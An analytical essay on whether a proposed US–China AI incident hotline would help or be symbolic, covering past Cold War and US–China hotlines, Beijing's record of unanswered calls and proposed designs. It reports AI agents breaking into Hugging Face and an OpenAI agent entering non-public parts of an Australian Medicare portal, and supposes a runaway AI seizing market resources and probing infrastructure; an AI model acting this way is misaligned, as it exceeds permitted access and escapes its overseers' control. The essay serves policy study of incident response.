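# Would AI crisis hotlines work? The case that they would be symbolic or counterproductive, and the replies

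## What an AI crisis hotline is, and what its critics claim

A hotline is a standing, direct voice or text link between two governments for urgent use. An AI crisis hotline would let one government tell the other within minutes that an AI system has malfunctioned, escaped its operators' control or been stolen, before the other government mistakes the event for an attack. Researchers were proposing such a line between the United States and China by 2024, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set one up. Critics doubt that it would achieve anything, and some expect it to make matters worse.

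### The 1963 link and its relatives

The model for an AI crisis hotline is the line between Washington and Moscow. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, while their leaders bargained through slow diplomatic channels. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, recounts that Soviet diplomats in Washington handed their messages to a telegraph runner. Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador, later remembered praying that the man would go straight to the Western Union office and not stop to chat with a girl on the way. The two governments signed their hotline agreement in 1963. The resulting Direct Communications Link carried text, unlike the red telephone shown in films. Leaders used it to try to ease tensions in several crises, including during the Six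 Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

Faster communication was the right remedy for the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, because both leaders were already writing to each other and the main problem was slow delivery. A faster link does not help a government that does not want to write or does not trust what it reads.

People use the word hotline for links between very different people. A leader-to-leader line connects heads of state or government, as the Direct Communications Link does and as the Beijing–Washington hotline has done since 1998. A defence line connects ministries or commanders; the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed on theirs, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. A notification centre is an office whose duty officers exchange notifications, which are messages telling another state of an event or a planned activity, usually in an agreed format. The best-known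 examples are the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Leaders use a hotline to bargain, officers use a defence line to explain what their forces are doing, and the staff of a notification centre mostly send forms, many of them when there is no crisis.

All of these are confidence-building measures, steps such as notifications or visits that aim to reduce fear and misreading between rivals without limiting their arms. Washington and Moscow made two such agreements, neither of which cut any warheads. In the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, they agreed to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons and to give warning of certain planned missile launches. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was meant to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies.

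### The case for a line on AI

In June 2024, a few weeks after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first government talks on AI, Ruhl, a researcher at the philanthropic organisation Founders Pledge, called for the two countries to open an AI hotline, or at least to agree explicitly to discuss AI incidents on their existing lines. He also wanted an AI counterpart to the 1971 agreement, under which each side could notify the other of major training runs (the long computations that produce a new model) and new AI-enabled military systems. These measures appealed to him partly because they don't touch the dispute over American export controls on advanced chips. He argues that testing will not catch everything, especially when competitors are in a hurry, so governments need another layer of defence to contain the accidents that prevention misses.

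He gives two scenarios. In the first, an autonomous American military system in the South China Sea malfunctions or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, and the American military would want to tell the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, that the system's behavior is unintended. In the second, China learns that a highly advanced AI system trained by a third country's leading civilian lab has started to behave strangely, accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems connected with critical infrastructure. Beijing calls Washington, and the two may have only minutes to act together.

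A hotline would face a different problem in each case. In the South China Sea, the caller is reporting a malfunction in its own weapon, and the listener has good reason to wonder whether that is a cover story. In the foreign laboratory case, neither government owns the program at fault, so the caller gains less by lying. But the value of the warning depends on what the two governments could do about the program within minutes, which Ruhl leaves open.

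He expects the politics to be manageable but the follow-through to be hard. Beijing has a history of ignoring crisis lines, and he sees this as a reason to work harder at making their use a habit.

Two years later, Karson and Koh proposed a more detailed design in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. They published it after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met in Beijing in May 2026 and China's foreign ministry had announced government talks on AI. They argue that the existing lines are too slow, since a call on the Defense Telephone Link takes 48 hours' notice to set up, and that the people who would answer lack the specialist knowledge to judge whether an AI failure matters. They add that the two governments share no definitions or procedures for such events, and that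 political disputes tend to disrupt the lines themselves.

The channel Karson and Koh have in mind would carry almost nothing but technical facts about incidents. Officials would not use it to assign blame, trade intelligence or argue about global AI governance. Participation would be voluntary. The channel would cover dangers that both countries share, such as misuse by non-state groups, malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders. Diplomats would use other channels if one state deliberately attacked the other with AI. Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, misbehaves, or is compromised or misused, endangering life or property and requiring an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes a gradual decline in a model's performance.

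Karson and Koh suggest the State Department for the American end, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with the leading AI developers. Staffing could follow the model of the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, where a State Department official is director and a senior military officer is deputy, except that the deputy would come from CAISI. The Chinese end could sit in the foreign ministry, supported by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI there, or the regulator could take the lead. Karson and Koh's proposal is therefore much closer to a notification centre, although newspapers often call it a hotline.

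They prefer civilian hosts because they think military institutions are especially exposed to political disruption. That seems right, but a defence line would suit Ruhl's first scenario better. The people who most need to hear that a drone swarm is malfunctioning are the PLA officers watching it, and a message that goes from the State Department to the Chinese foreign ministry and then to the military may reach them too late. The two proposals may need two different lines.

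Karson and Koh also anticipate an American worry that Beijing will demand concessions for taking part. They reply that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both feel they need it, and they see signs that both are starting to feel this way. Anthropic, an American AI company, restricted the release of its model Mythos, which appears to have pushed the Trump administration towards more oversight of advanced models. China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. This is evidence that both governments worry about AI, but it is less clear that they worry about the same incidents, which a notification channel requires.

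### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with models from the American company OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, that summer during what was supposed to be a safety exercise. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made an incident channel a priority in the talks before the summit. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, writes that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

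The White House announced the result on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints both passages, each three sentences long.

| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
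| Status of the talks | the two countries "established" them | the two sides agree on their "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The incident channel | agreement "to establish" one for "SI incidents" | agreement "to establish" one for "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | none | none |
| Operators and reply times | none | none |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The disagreement over the name probably doesn't matter, but the two governments will have to agree on what it means before they can set a threshold. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, and an "SI incident" in that sense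 would exclude everything that went wrong with AI in 2026.

More importantly, both texts describe the channel as something still to be created. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the channel and the dialogue together as the seventh of eight outcomes. According to the same document, the two militaries promised a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so the defence side of the problem is being handled separately.

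Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and he spoke of a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports more specifically that either government could use the channel to swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. A channel of that kind would not cover Ruhl's second scenario, in which the runaway system belongs to a third country. The same article notes that nobody had publicly said who would staff the channel, what would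 count as reportable, or what either side should do after an alert.

How often a hotline would be used depends heavily on the threshold for calling. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. The company found no sign that the model had reached individual patients' records. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for a call would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. By that test, Washington should have called if the service had been Chinese. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as a cyberattack, launched by an AI system by accident,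 that knocks out a hospital. By his test, or the definition in Karson and Koh, there would have been nothing to report. A hotline would be busy under Triolo's threshold but might go unused for years under Chan's, and an observer could not easily tell whether it had failed or there had been nothing to report.

The threshold also determines who should answer. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, thinks an incident affecting nuclear command and control must reach both leaders quickly, whereas technical staff should handle an agent that has strayed into a statistics portal. Stephen Wu, an investor, made a similar point in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, saying that what matters is whether the text defines an incident, and who is at each end of the line.

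The dialogue was due in November, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th, around the Asia-Pacific summit there. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Back in Washington the next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details or date, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. Bessent then told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions. Neither government included that understanding in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

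None of these accounts mentions a session of the dialogue itself or terms for the incident channel. Officials may have met without announcing it. As of late November 2026, the public record showed only an agreed intention to set up the AI incident channel, with no operator, trigger or reply time.

### Two charges, and a way to test them

Critics of such lines tend to call them both symbolic and counterproductive, but these are different claims. A symbolic line has no effect on crises, while a counterproductive one makes some crises worse or causes more of them.

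The September agreement is an obvious target for critics who call AI crisis hotlines symbolic. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that if no agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a follow-up, the endorsement of two leaders yields "a channel rather than a process". Critics who call hotlines harmful instead challenge Karson and Koh's claim that a voluntary channel "costs little to establish". Such a channel is certainly cheap, but these critics are concerned about its other effects.

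The two charges also partly conflict. A line that nobody answers cannot leak secrets to the other side, and nobody can be deceived by a message they don't believe. A critic who predicts silence therefore cannot also claim the harms that come from talking. Other harms can occur without a call. A government may take more risks because it assumes the line would work in a crisis, and politicians may point to the line when someone asks them for limits on dangerous systems. Only by relying on harms like these can a critic say, without contradiction, that a line would be both useless in a crisis and harmful.

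In Ruhl's first scenario, a hotline helps only if four things happen. An American commander has to learn that the swarm has failed before the PLA reacts. Someone with authority has to decide to tell the Chinese. A Chinese official has to take the call. And the people who command the Chinese response have to believe that the failure is an accident, although an attacker would also claim a malfunction. Such a claim is cheap talk, a message that a dishonest sender can send as easily as an honest one. The chance that the hotline helps is therefore the product of the four probabilities.

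In an example with assumed figures, a government learns of the incident in time in half of all crises (0.5) and sends a warning in six out of ten of those (0.6). The other side answers four of every ten warnings (0.4) and believes half of those it answers (0.5).

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06

If, out of 100 crises, a government notices 50 in time, sends a warning in 30, gets an answer in 12 and is believed in 6, the hotline helps in 6 of the 100. These numbers are hypothetical, and real ones would be hard to get because, as Ruhl observes, most crisis communication is classified and nobody can rerun history without the hotline.

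The arithmetic is still useful because it shows that the product can be small even when no single factor is very low. The product also can't exceed the smallest factor. If the other side answers only four calls in ten, the line would fail in 60 of 100 crises even with perfect detection, candour and trust. Each figure is conditional on the step before it and has to describe crises, since a rival that answers reliably in quiet months may not do so during a crisis. The line can be credited with at most 6 of the 100 crises, because an embassy or a public statement would have worked in some of those cases.

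Four drawbacks reduce this benefit. A warning can reveal to a rival what the sender's systems can do and how they fail. One side can use the line for false reassurance, claiming that a hostile or dangerous event is harmless to delay the other side's response. A hotline may also encourage moral hazard, which means taking more risk because one expects protection from the consequences. And it may displace stricter agreements by letting governments settle for a shallow one, which requires little beyond what they would do anyway. Stan quotes a remark that lends some support to the worry about displacement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

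These costs could cancel the line's benefit even if they were small. Moral hazard is one example. Suppose, generously, that the line completely defuses the 6 per cent of crises in which it helps. If having it makes both governments slightly bolder, so that they stumble into 107 crises instead of 100, the line defuses between six and seven of them and leaves more than 100 unresolved. If better figures at the four steps meant that it helped in 30 crises of 100, the number of crises would have to grow by over 40 per cent before the line did net harm.

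A hotline may also be useful outside emergencies. Karson and Koh want officials to use the channel for regular exchanges, and there are separate proposals for a standing US–China dialogue on AI risk. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries can bear. He still sees talks as a confidence-building measure and a way for each government to understand the risks. These benefits do not depend on the four steps, because they do not require a crisis, so a proponent could accept the figure of 6 in 100 and still want the line.

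## Would the call be answered? The record of past hotlines

Of the four things that must happen before a warning helps, answering the call is the best documented. American officials have tried to reach Beijing in one emergency after another since 1999, and they have mostly received no answer or waited a long time for one. Critics who expect an AI hotline to go unused cite this record, and it is their best evidence.

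### The lines already in place

*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), an article in the online security policy magazine War on the Rocks, recounts the history of hotlines between the United States and China. In April 1998, two years after a confrontation in the Taiwan Strait, the two countries' foreign ministers announced a secure telephone link between their presidents. American defence officials proposed a line between the militaries in the early 2000s, and the two sides agreed on the Defense Telephone Link in February 2008. In 2015 they added video and designated the link for notices under a 2014 understanding on major military activities. In 2016 they set up a line for cybercrime.

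Stokes and Cooper (2020), in *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms*, mention two more hotlines. In 2013 the governments announced one between special representatives of the two presidents, though it is unclear whether it ever came into service. In 2015 they opened one for discussing objects in space, which connects an American military operations centre with a tracking institute in Beijing.

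Calls on the Defense Telephone Link are arranged in advance. According to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), one capital sends the other a request for a joint call or videoconference between senior officials, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond. The agreement doesn't prevent officials from talking at once. In practice, according to China Brief's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* (2024), a call goes through four stages (notification, agreement to talk, scheduling and the talk itself), and each needs approval from above on the Chinese side.

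David Sedney, who negotiated the line for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered the Americans' test calls and thanked them for holiday greetings. When a call was about something sensitive, he said, the staff promised to check with their leaders, and then nothing happened. Stokes and Cooper cite the political scientist Robert Pape, who found that the two sides used the line only four times from its start through 2014.

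### Seven crises

Freeman and McFarland recount most of the crises in this table. The 2009 case comes from Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy, who described it to Fortune.

| Crisis | How American officials tried to reach the Chinese | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1999: American forces bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Clinton calls Jiang Zemin, the Chinese leader | Jiang refuses the call for several days and suspends military contacts |
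| 2001: a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide | The US ambassador calls the foreign ministry | The ministry answers after 12 hours |
| 2009: Chinese vessels surround an American surveillance ship | Officials ring the Chinese military | Nobody picks up; the two sides talk about 24 hours later |
| 2016: a Chinese vessel seizes an American underwater drone | Radio messages to the vessel | The crew acknowledge the messages, then ignore them |
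| 2020: Beijing fears an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley calls on the Defense Telephone Link | His counterpart takes the call |
| 2022: Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House, visits Taiwan | Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and Milley try to reach their counterparts | Neither gets through |
| 2023: an American fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon | Austin requests a call on the Defense Telephone Link | The defence minister, Wei Fenghe, declines |

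The table shows one success in seven, but some of its rows do not test a hotline. In 2001 the defence line did not yet exist, and the ambassador was making an ordinary call to a ministry. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, had to track down her Chinese counterpart at a barbecue in Argentina, where his hosts brought him a telephone. According to an account quoted in Geographical's *Why the US and China’s relationship is vital*, she begged him to make his leaders answer. Her story is good evidence of how Beijing behaves in a crisis, but it does not involve the presidential link. In 2016 the Americans radioed the ship, and nobody seems to have tried the defence line. It is unclear which channel was used in 2022. Beijing suspended the military hotline that August in protest at Pelosi's visit and agreed to restore it only in November 2023, according to UA.News' *US and China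 agree to develop crisis communication*.

That leaves four fairly clear tests of a hotline, in 1999, 2009, 2020 and 2023, and a probable one in 2022. Beijing took the call promptly in one of the five. The worked example earlier assumed a rate of four in ten. If the rate is one in five and the other assumed figures stay the same, the line would help in 3 crises out of 100.

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03

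Five cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, though. If they are treated as independent draws, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5 to 72 per cent. Across that range, the line would help in anywhere from fewer than 1 crisis in 1,000 to about 11 in 100.

The publicly known cases are not a random sample. Refused calls get into the newspapers because American officials complain about them, while a call that calms a crisis may stay secret for years. In its 2016 report on China's armed forces, the Pentagon revealed that the PLA had used the defence line to request a call with the head of the US Navy after American operations in the South China Sea. Stokes and Cooper mention this only in passing, but it is a case of China using the hotline when American ships worried it. There may be other such cases, but probably not many, because people who have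 worked with the classified record are also unimpressed by the hotlines. Evan Medeiros, who ran Asia policy at the National Security Council, asked on a podcast in which US–China crisis the hotlines had ever been useful, and answered "not many".

### The call that got through

In October 2020, rumours circulated that the Trump administration planned to attack Chinese-claimed islands in the South China Sea. South China Morning Post's *China-US tension* called them unfounded, but an analyst in Singapore told the paper that some in China suspected Trump of wanting a military incident to improve his chances of re-election. Chinese worries reached the Pentagon partly through Track 2 talks, which are unofficial meetings between experts and former officials of the two countries. Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then used the defence line to reassure his Chinese counterpart that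 Trump would not manufacture a crisis before the election.

China Brief concludes from cases like this that Beijing ignores calls unless it fears escalation, so a refused call is a sign that Chinese leaders see no immediate danger. Zhao, an expert interviewed by the Institute for Security and Technology (2024), similarly says that when China really worries a crisis will escalate, it prefers private, direct contact with the other government and looks for a go-between if it has no direct channel. If this is right, the silence over the balloon is weak evidence of what would happen in a real emergency, and the record is much less damning than the table suggests.

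This rule is difficult to disprove, because anyone who counts every silence as proof that Beijing was calm will never find a counterexample. Testing it requires separate evidence of what Chinese leaders feared at the time. That evidence exists for 2020, in the Track 2 talks and the press reports, but one confirmed case is a weak basis for trusting a hotline with a country's safety.

The other problem is worse for an AI hotline. In 2020 the Chinese side already knew what it was afraid of and wanted an explanation. A warning about an AI accident would usually concern a danger that the other side had not yet noticed, so a government that answers only when it is frightened will miss those calls. Milley's call also came after weeks of rumour and preparation, and the two militaries' working group on crisis communications was meeting at about the same time. An AI agent that escapes from a laboratory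 overnight would leave no time for preparation or meetings.

### Why Beijing stays silent, and what an AI accident would change

Freeman and McFarland offer several explanations for the pattern, and some of them apply to AI accidents much better than others.

The simplest explanation for unanswered calls is a lack of authority. Information in the Chinese system mostly travels downwards, and people below the top have little power to decide anything. An official who talked to a foreign government on his own initiative could also be accused of serving foreign interests. So nobody wants to speak to Washington until the leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. Even the defence minister is of limited help. Dong Jun, who held the post in 2024, did not sit on the Central Military Commission, which directs the armed forces, and China Brief describes his job as largely military diplomacy.

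An AI line would face almost the same obstacle, and the speed of AI incidents would make it worse. A duty officer at the Chinese foreign ministry or the internet regulator, the two hosts that Karson and Koh suggest, would need permission just as a colonel does. But Beijing can delegate when it wants to. Along the disputed border with India, battalion and brigade commanders use at least six hotlines to talk as soon as something goes wrong, and China Brief calls these the only Chinese hotlines that work without the 48-hour procedure. The border clashes are frequent and local, and the commanders on both sides know the area. The technical staff on an AI line would need similar freedom.

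The space line of 2015 is a more modest precedent, but closer to AI in subject. Before it opened, an American warning about a possible collision in orbit passed from the military's space centre to the Pentagon, then to the State Department, the embassy in Beijing and finally a contact there. The line let the two countries' technical staff write to each other directly. The governments could agree on it probably because reporting a possible satellite collision reveals little about either side.

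A government can also gain from not answering. Chinese strategists write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain bargaining power, and quick reassurance would give up those chances. Wang Xue of Nanjing University, quoted in China Brief, says that China "deliberately refuses calls and delays communication to demonstrate resolve". She adds that the pressure helps to prevent accidental escalation, so in her account the silence is a form of crisis management. Michael Green, a former American official, is less charitable in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, where he says "They want us to be anxious and nervous".

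Refusing a call gives leverage only if the caller wants something from the conversation and the other side can do without it. In 2023, Austin wanted to explain why the US had shot down the balloon and to ease tensions. Wei declined on the grounds that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere", and lost little by doing so. An AI accident could reverse these positions. If an American company's AI agents were spreading through Chinese hospital networks and the company knew how to stop them, Beijing would need the conversation, and refusing it would harm China more with each hour.

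The embassy bombing is the closest case in the record to an accident in which the caller is at fault, and it is discouraging. Clinton was calling to apologise for an American mistake, and Jiang still refused to speak to him for days. But by then nothing Clinton said could have protected anyone. Beijing gave up very little by waiting, and it could show the Chinese public that it was angry. It would have much the same reason to refuse an apology for an AI accident once the damage was over. During the accident, it would have a reason to read the technical details, and probably a reason to wait before replying. This is an argument for keeping apologies, blame and compensation off the line, as Karson and Koh propose.

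When the fault lies on the Chinese side, a hotline depends on Beijing volunteering the facts. The balloon incident suggests it might be slow to do so. While a Chinese balloon, which Beijing described as a civilian weather craft, drifted over the United States for several days, American diplomats asked about it and at first got no reply. RSIS's *A Crisis in Communication*, a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, says that Beijing then shared information slowly, evidently because it thought the balloon unimportant. By the time it understood otherwise, the American secretary of state had cancelled a visit and the balloon was down. The comparison fails if the balloon was spying, as Washington maintains, because a government caught spying has different reasons for silence from one that has had an accident.

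Freeman and McFarland also argue that the two governments may not agree on what a crisis is. Beijing took the 2020 call because it thought an attack might be coming, and refused the 2023 call about an episode that alarmed Washington far more than it alarmed China. The disagreement could be even wider for AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 caused an uproar in the United States, yet a Chinese duty officer who read that several hundred programs had entered an American website for developers might reasonably have filed the message without acting on it. Unless the two sides agree on a threshold in advance, each will apply its own.

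Freeman and McFarland also point to the difference in power. Hu Bo, a maritime specialist at Peking University, argues that the Americans and Soviets were evenly matched while the Americans and Chinese are not, so Beijing cannot be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University adds that China cares more about building its ability to retaliate, and keeping it secret, than about reassuring its rival. The argument has limits even for the armed forces, since Hu himself has called for a new hotline between regional commanders. It probably applies less to AI. Lonergan (2026) reports in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that Treasury Secretary Bessent speaks of the two countries as "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". In any case, weakness gives Beijing much less reason to leave someone else's warning unread than to hide its own failures.

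Political obstacles are harder to get around. Beijing believes that lasting stability depends on Washington accepting its political system and core interests. It regards crisis lines as a distraction from that, and as "seatbelts for speeders", the phrase from which Freeman and McFarland take their title. It therefore suspends contacts to show displeasure. In 2014 it stopped taking part in a joint working group on cybersecurity after the United States indicted Chinese hackers. In 2018 it cancelled the second meeting of a new dialogue between the two joint staffs in protest at sanctions on a department of the PLA. According to one Australian analyst, it has twice cut the defence line for long periods.

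The cybercrime line is the closest precedent for an AI incident channel, because both deal with intrusions into computer systems by attackers who may or may not work for a state. In 2020 Stokes and Cooper wrote that hopes for a cyber hotline seemed to have collapsed, along with the rest of the cooperation that the two presidents announced in 2015. A cybercrime line is largely civilian, so putting the AI channel in civilian hands, as Karson and Koh recommend, may protect it less than they hope.

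AI is also central to the current US-China dispute. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that days before the two leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Washington stepped up efforts to keep advanced AI technology from China, and the Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. An AI hotline would be an obvious channel for Beijing to suspend the next time that happens.

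### Why the Soviet line was different

Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times. Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, called it "invaluable in major crises" in 1983. That is a user's opinion, and nobody can show that any of those crises would have ended in war without the line. But the Soviets did at least read messages and reply, whereas China has a poor record of doing so.

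The United States and the Soviet Union built their hotline after frightening each other badly in the missile crisis of 1962. Messages had been slow, and Miller (2020) recounts that at one point Kennedy and his advisers had contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess which one to believe. Both leaders came out of the crisis wanting a better way to write to each other. Both sides also had large nuclear forces, and each worried that the other might strike first because it feared a first strike itself, which the economist Thomas Schelling called the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". A government in that position answers the hotline because it has a strong interest in calming its rival.

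Beijing and Washington have no such shared memory, but they do have an older one from 1950, when China warned indirectly that it would enter the Korean War if American forces crossed the 38th parallel. Washington never asked Beijing whether it meant the threat, and the crossing ended in disaster. That failure to communicate was American, so the problem is not unique to China.

Some experts conclude that only a scare on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis would give the United States and China a working hotline. Freeman and McFarland think it reckless to wait for one. For AI, the question is whether the two countries could develop a shared fear without a disaster. Both governments now say publicly that AI must stay under human control, which is more common ground than they have on Taiwan. But the incidents of 2026 mostly involved American models and American victims, so China has so far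 had little direct experience of the danger.

### Text and receipts

If the main trouble is that Chinese officials need permission to speak, a hotline that does not require anyone to speak might help. Freeman and McFarland take up Ruhl's idea of using text instead of voice. Text gives leaders time to read and think, which is also why the Washington–Moscow line used telegraph equipment, and a text link is easier to protect if a conflict damages the network. Stokes and Cooper add that with written messages leaders need not rely on an interpreter working at speed.

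The other idea is for the receiving end to send a receipt, confirming that a message had arrived without giving a formal reply. A fairly junior officer could send it, since it commits his government to nothing, and his superiors could consult for as long as they liked.

Under the present procedure, a request on the Defense Telephone Link conveys little more than a wish to talk, and the caller can't pass on the content until a senior person agrees to listen. A text line would deliver the content in the first message. If the United States sent a warning that an AI agent was attacking a certain kind of hospital software, with instructions for blocking it, China would have that information even if nobody in Beijing replied.

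For warnings of that kind, the third step in the chain is delivery, and it no longer matters much whether the Chinese side replies. If nine in ten messages reach the right people (again an assumed figure) and the other assumptions stay the same, the line helps in between 13 and 14 of every 100 crises.

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.135

That is more than four times the result with the historical answering rate. Most of the remaining failures come from late detection, reluctance to send and disbelief.

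A receipt does not solve the problem of deliberate silence. In 2016 the Chinese crew acknowledged the American radio messages about the seized drone but did nothing. The staff who told Sedney's colleagues that they would check with their leaders were, in effect, giving a receipt too. In those cases the Americans wanted the other side to concede something or start a conversation, and a receipt does neither. The same problem arises in Ruhl's scenario of a malfunctioning drone swarm in the South China Sea, where the American commander needs to know that the PLA will hold its fire, not just that his message has arrived.

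Officials might even be reluctant to confirm that a warning arrived, because their government could not later deny receiving it. The simplest remedy is for the equipment to confirm delivery automatically.

Other proposals concern the people involved. Freeman and McFarland suggest that Washington appoint a non-political coordinator for China, attached to the National Security Council, who would stay in post when the administration changes. They also want the government to support Track 2 talks, which helped in 2020, and regret the closure of the US Institute of Peace, where both used to work. China Brief suggests bringing political commissars, the PLA officers who represent the Communist Party, into crisis calls, presumably because they have some of the authority that commanders lack. Stokes and Cooper advise American officials to find out whether and how messages to Chinese diplomats reach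 the Central Military Commission. This matters for AI too, because a warning to the foreign ministry is of little use if the people who run the networks or the air defences don't hear about it until the next day.

### The working group and the unsigned memorandum

The two defence departments are trying to improve their own lines separately from the AI channel. Their Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) gives the Pentagon's account. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA's office for international military cooperation. They agreed that practical communication measures were important, and discussed "additional channels" for managing crises, which the Pentagon did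 not specify.

The Chinese defence ministry counts this as the group's fourth meeting, according to its statement in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), though some newspapers reported it as the first. The group goes back to 2020, when it met in the tense week before the American election. AFP's *US welcomes plans for crisis-communications working group with China* (2024) reports that in May 2024 the two defence chiefs were planning to convene it by the end of that year. The Pentagon calls the talks annual, but if the ministry is counting from 2020, the group has met only four times in six years.

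The memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries promised in September matters more. American statements after the summit did not mention it, according to Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito*, and the Chinese announcement did not explain what the new mechanism would be.

This time the delay seems to come from Washington. Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of a mid-November South China Morning Post report, says that China proposed the memorandum and wants it, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much it should cover. The report rests on unnamed sources. If it is accurate, it is a reason to be careful with the stereotype of an eager Washington and a reluctant Beijing. But it fits Freeman and McFarland's account quite well. They point out that China negotiated new crisis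 arrangements after bad periods had ended, in 1998, 2008, 2014 and 2020, and then left them unused in the next emergency. China's eagerness to sign is therefore weak evidence that it will answer a call in a crisis.

Xi raised the subject again in Shenzhen on 19 November, when he met Trump and Vladimir Putin together and called for crisis communication and prevention mechanisms. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports this and a separate round of naval safety talks that ended on 20 November, but does not mention a signature on the memorandum.

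For AI, much would depend on whether the text lets duty officers acknowledge a message without asking their leaders and whether it shortens the 48-hour window. The experts in Kommersant's summary think the existing military arrangements can handle only tactical incidents, such as an accidental collision at sea or in the air, and would be no use in a confrontation over Taiwan. A drone swarm that has lost its link to its operators is a tactical incident, at least for the first few minutes.

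## Would a government know soon enough to call?

Critics argue that a government might learn of an AI incident too late for a warning to help, an objection that hardly applied to older hotlines. A commander whose drones stop responding knows at once that something has gone wrong. But the AI incidents of 2026 mostly began inside private companies that were training and testing models, and the companies took days or months to find out what their own agents had done. Any delay in telling the government leaves even less time for a warning. Some critics add that AI systems act so fast that even a well-informed official would call too late.

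### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time (still 18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November.

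| Date (Australian time) | Days since the breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August | 54 | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | 84 | Services Australia finds the email in a daily sweep, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
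| 15 September | 88 | The agency confirms the weakness, rates the impact as low, tells the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline |
| 17 September | 90 | The responsible minister's senior advisers get a briefing |
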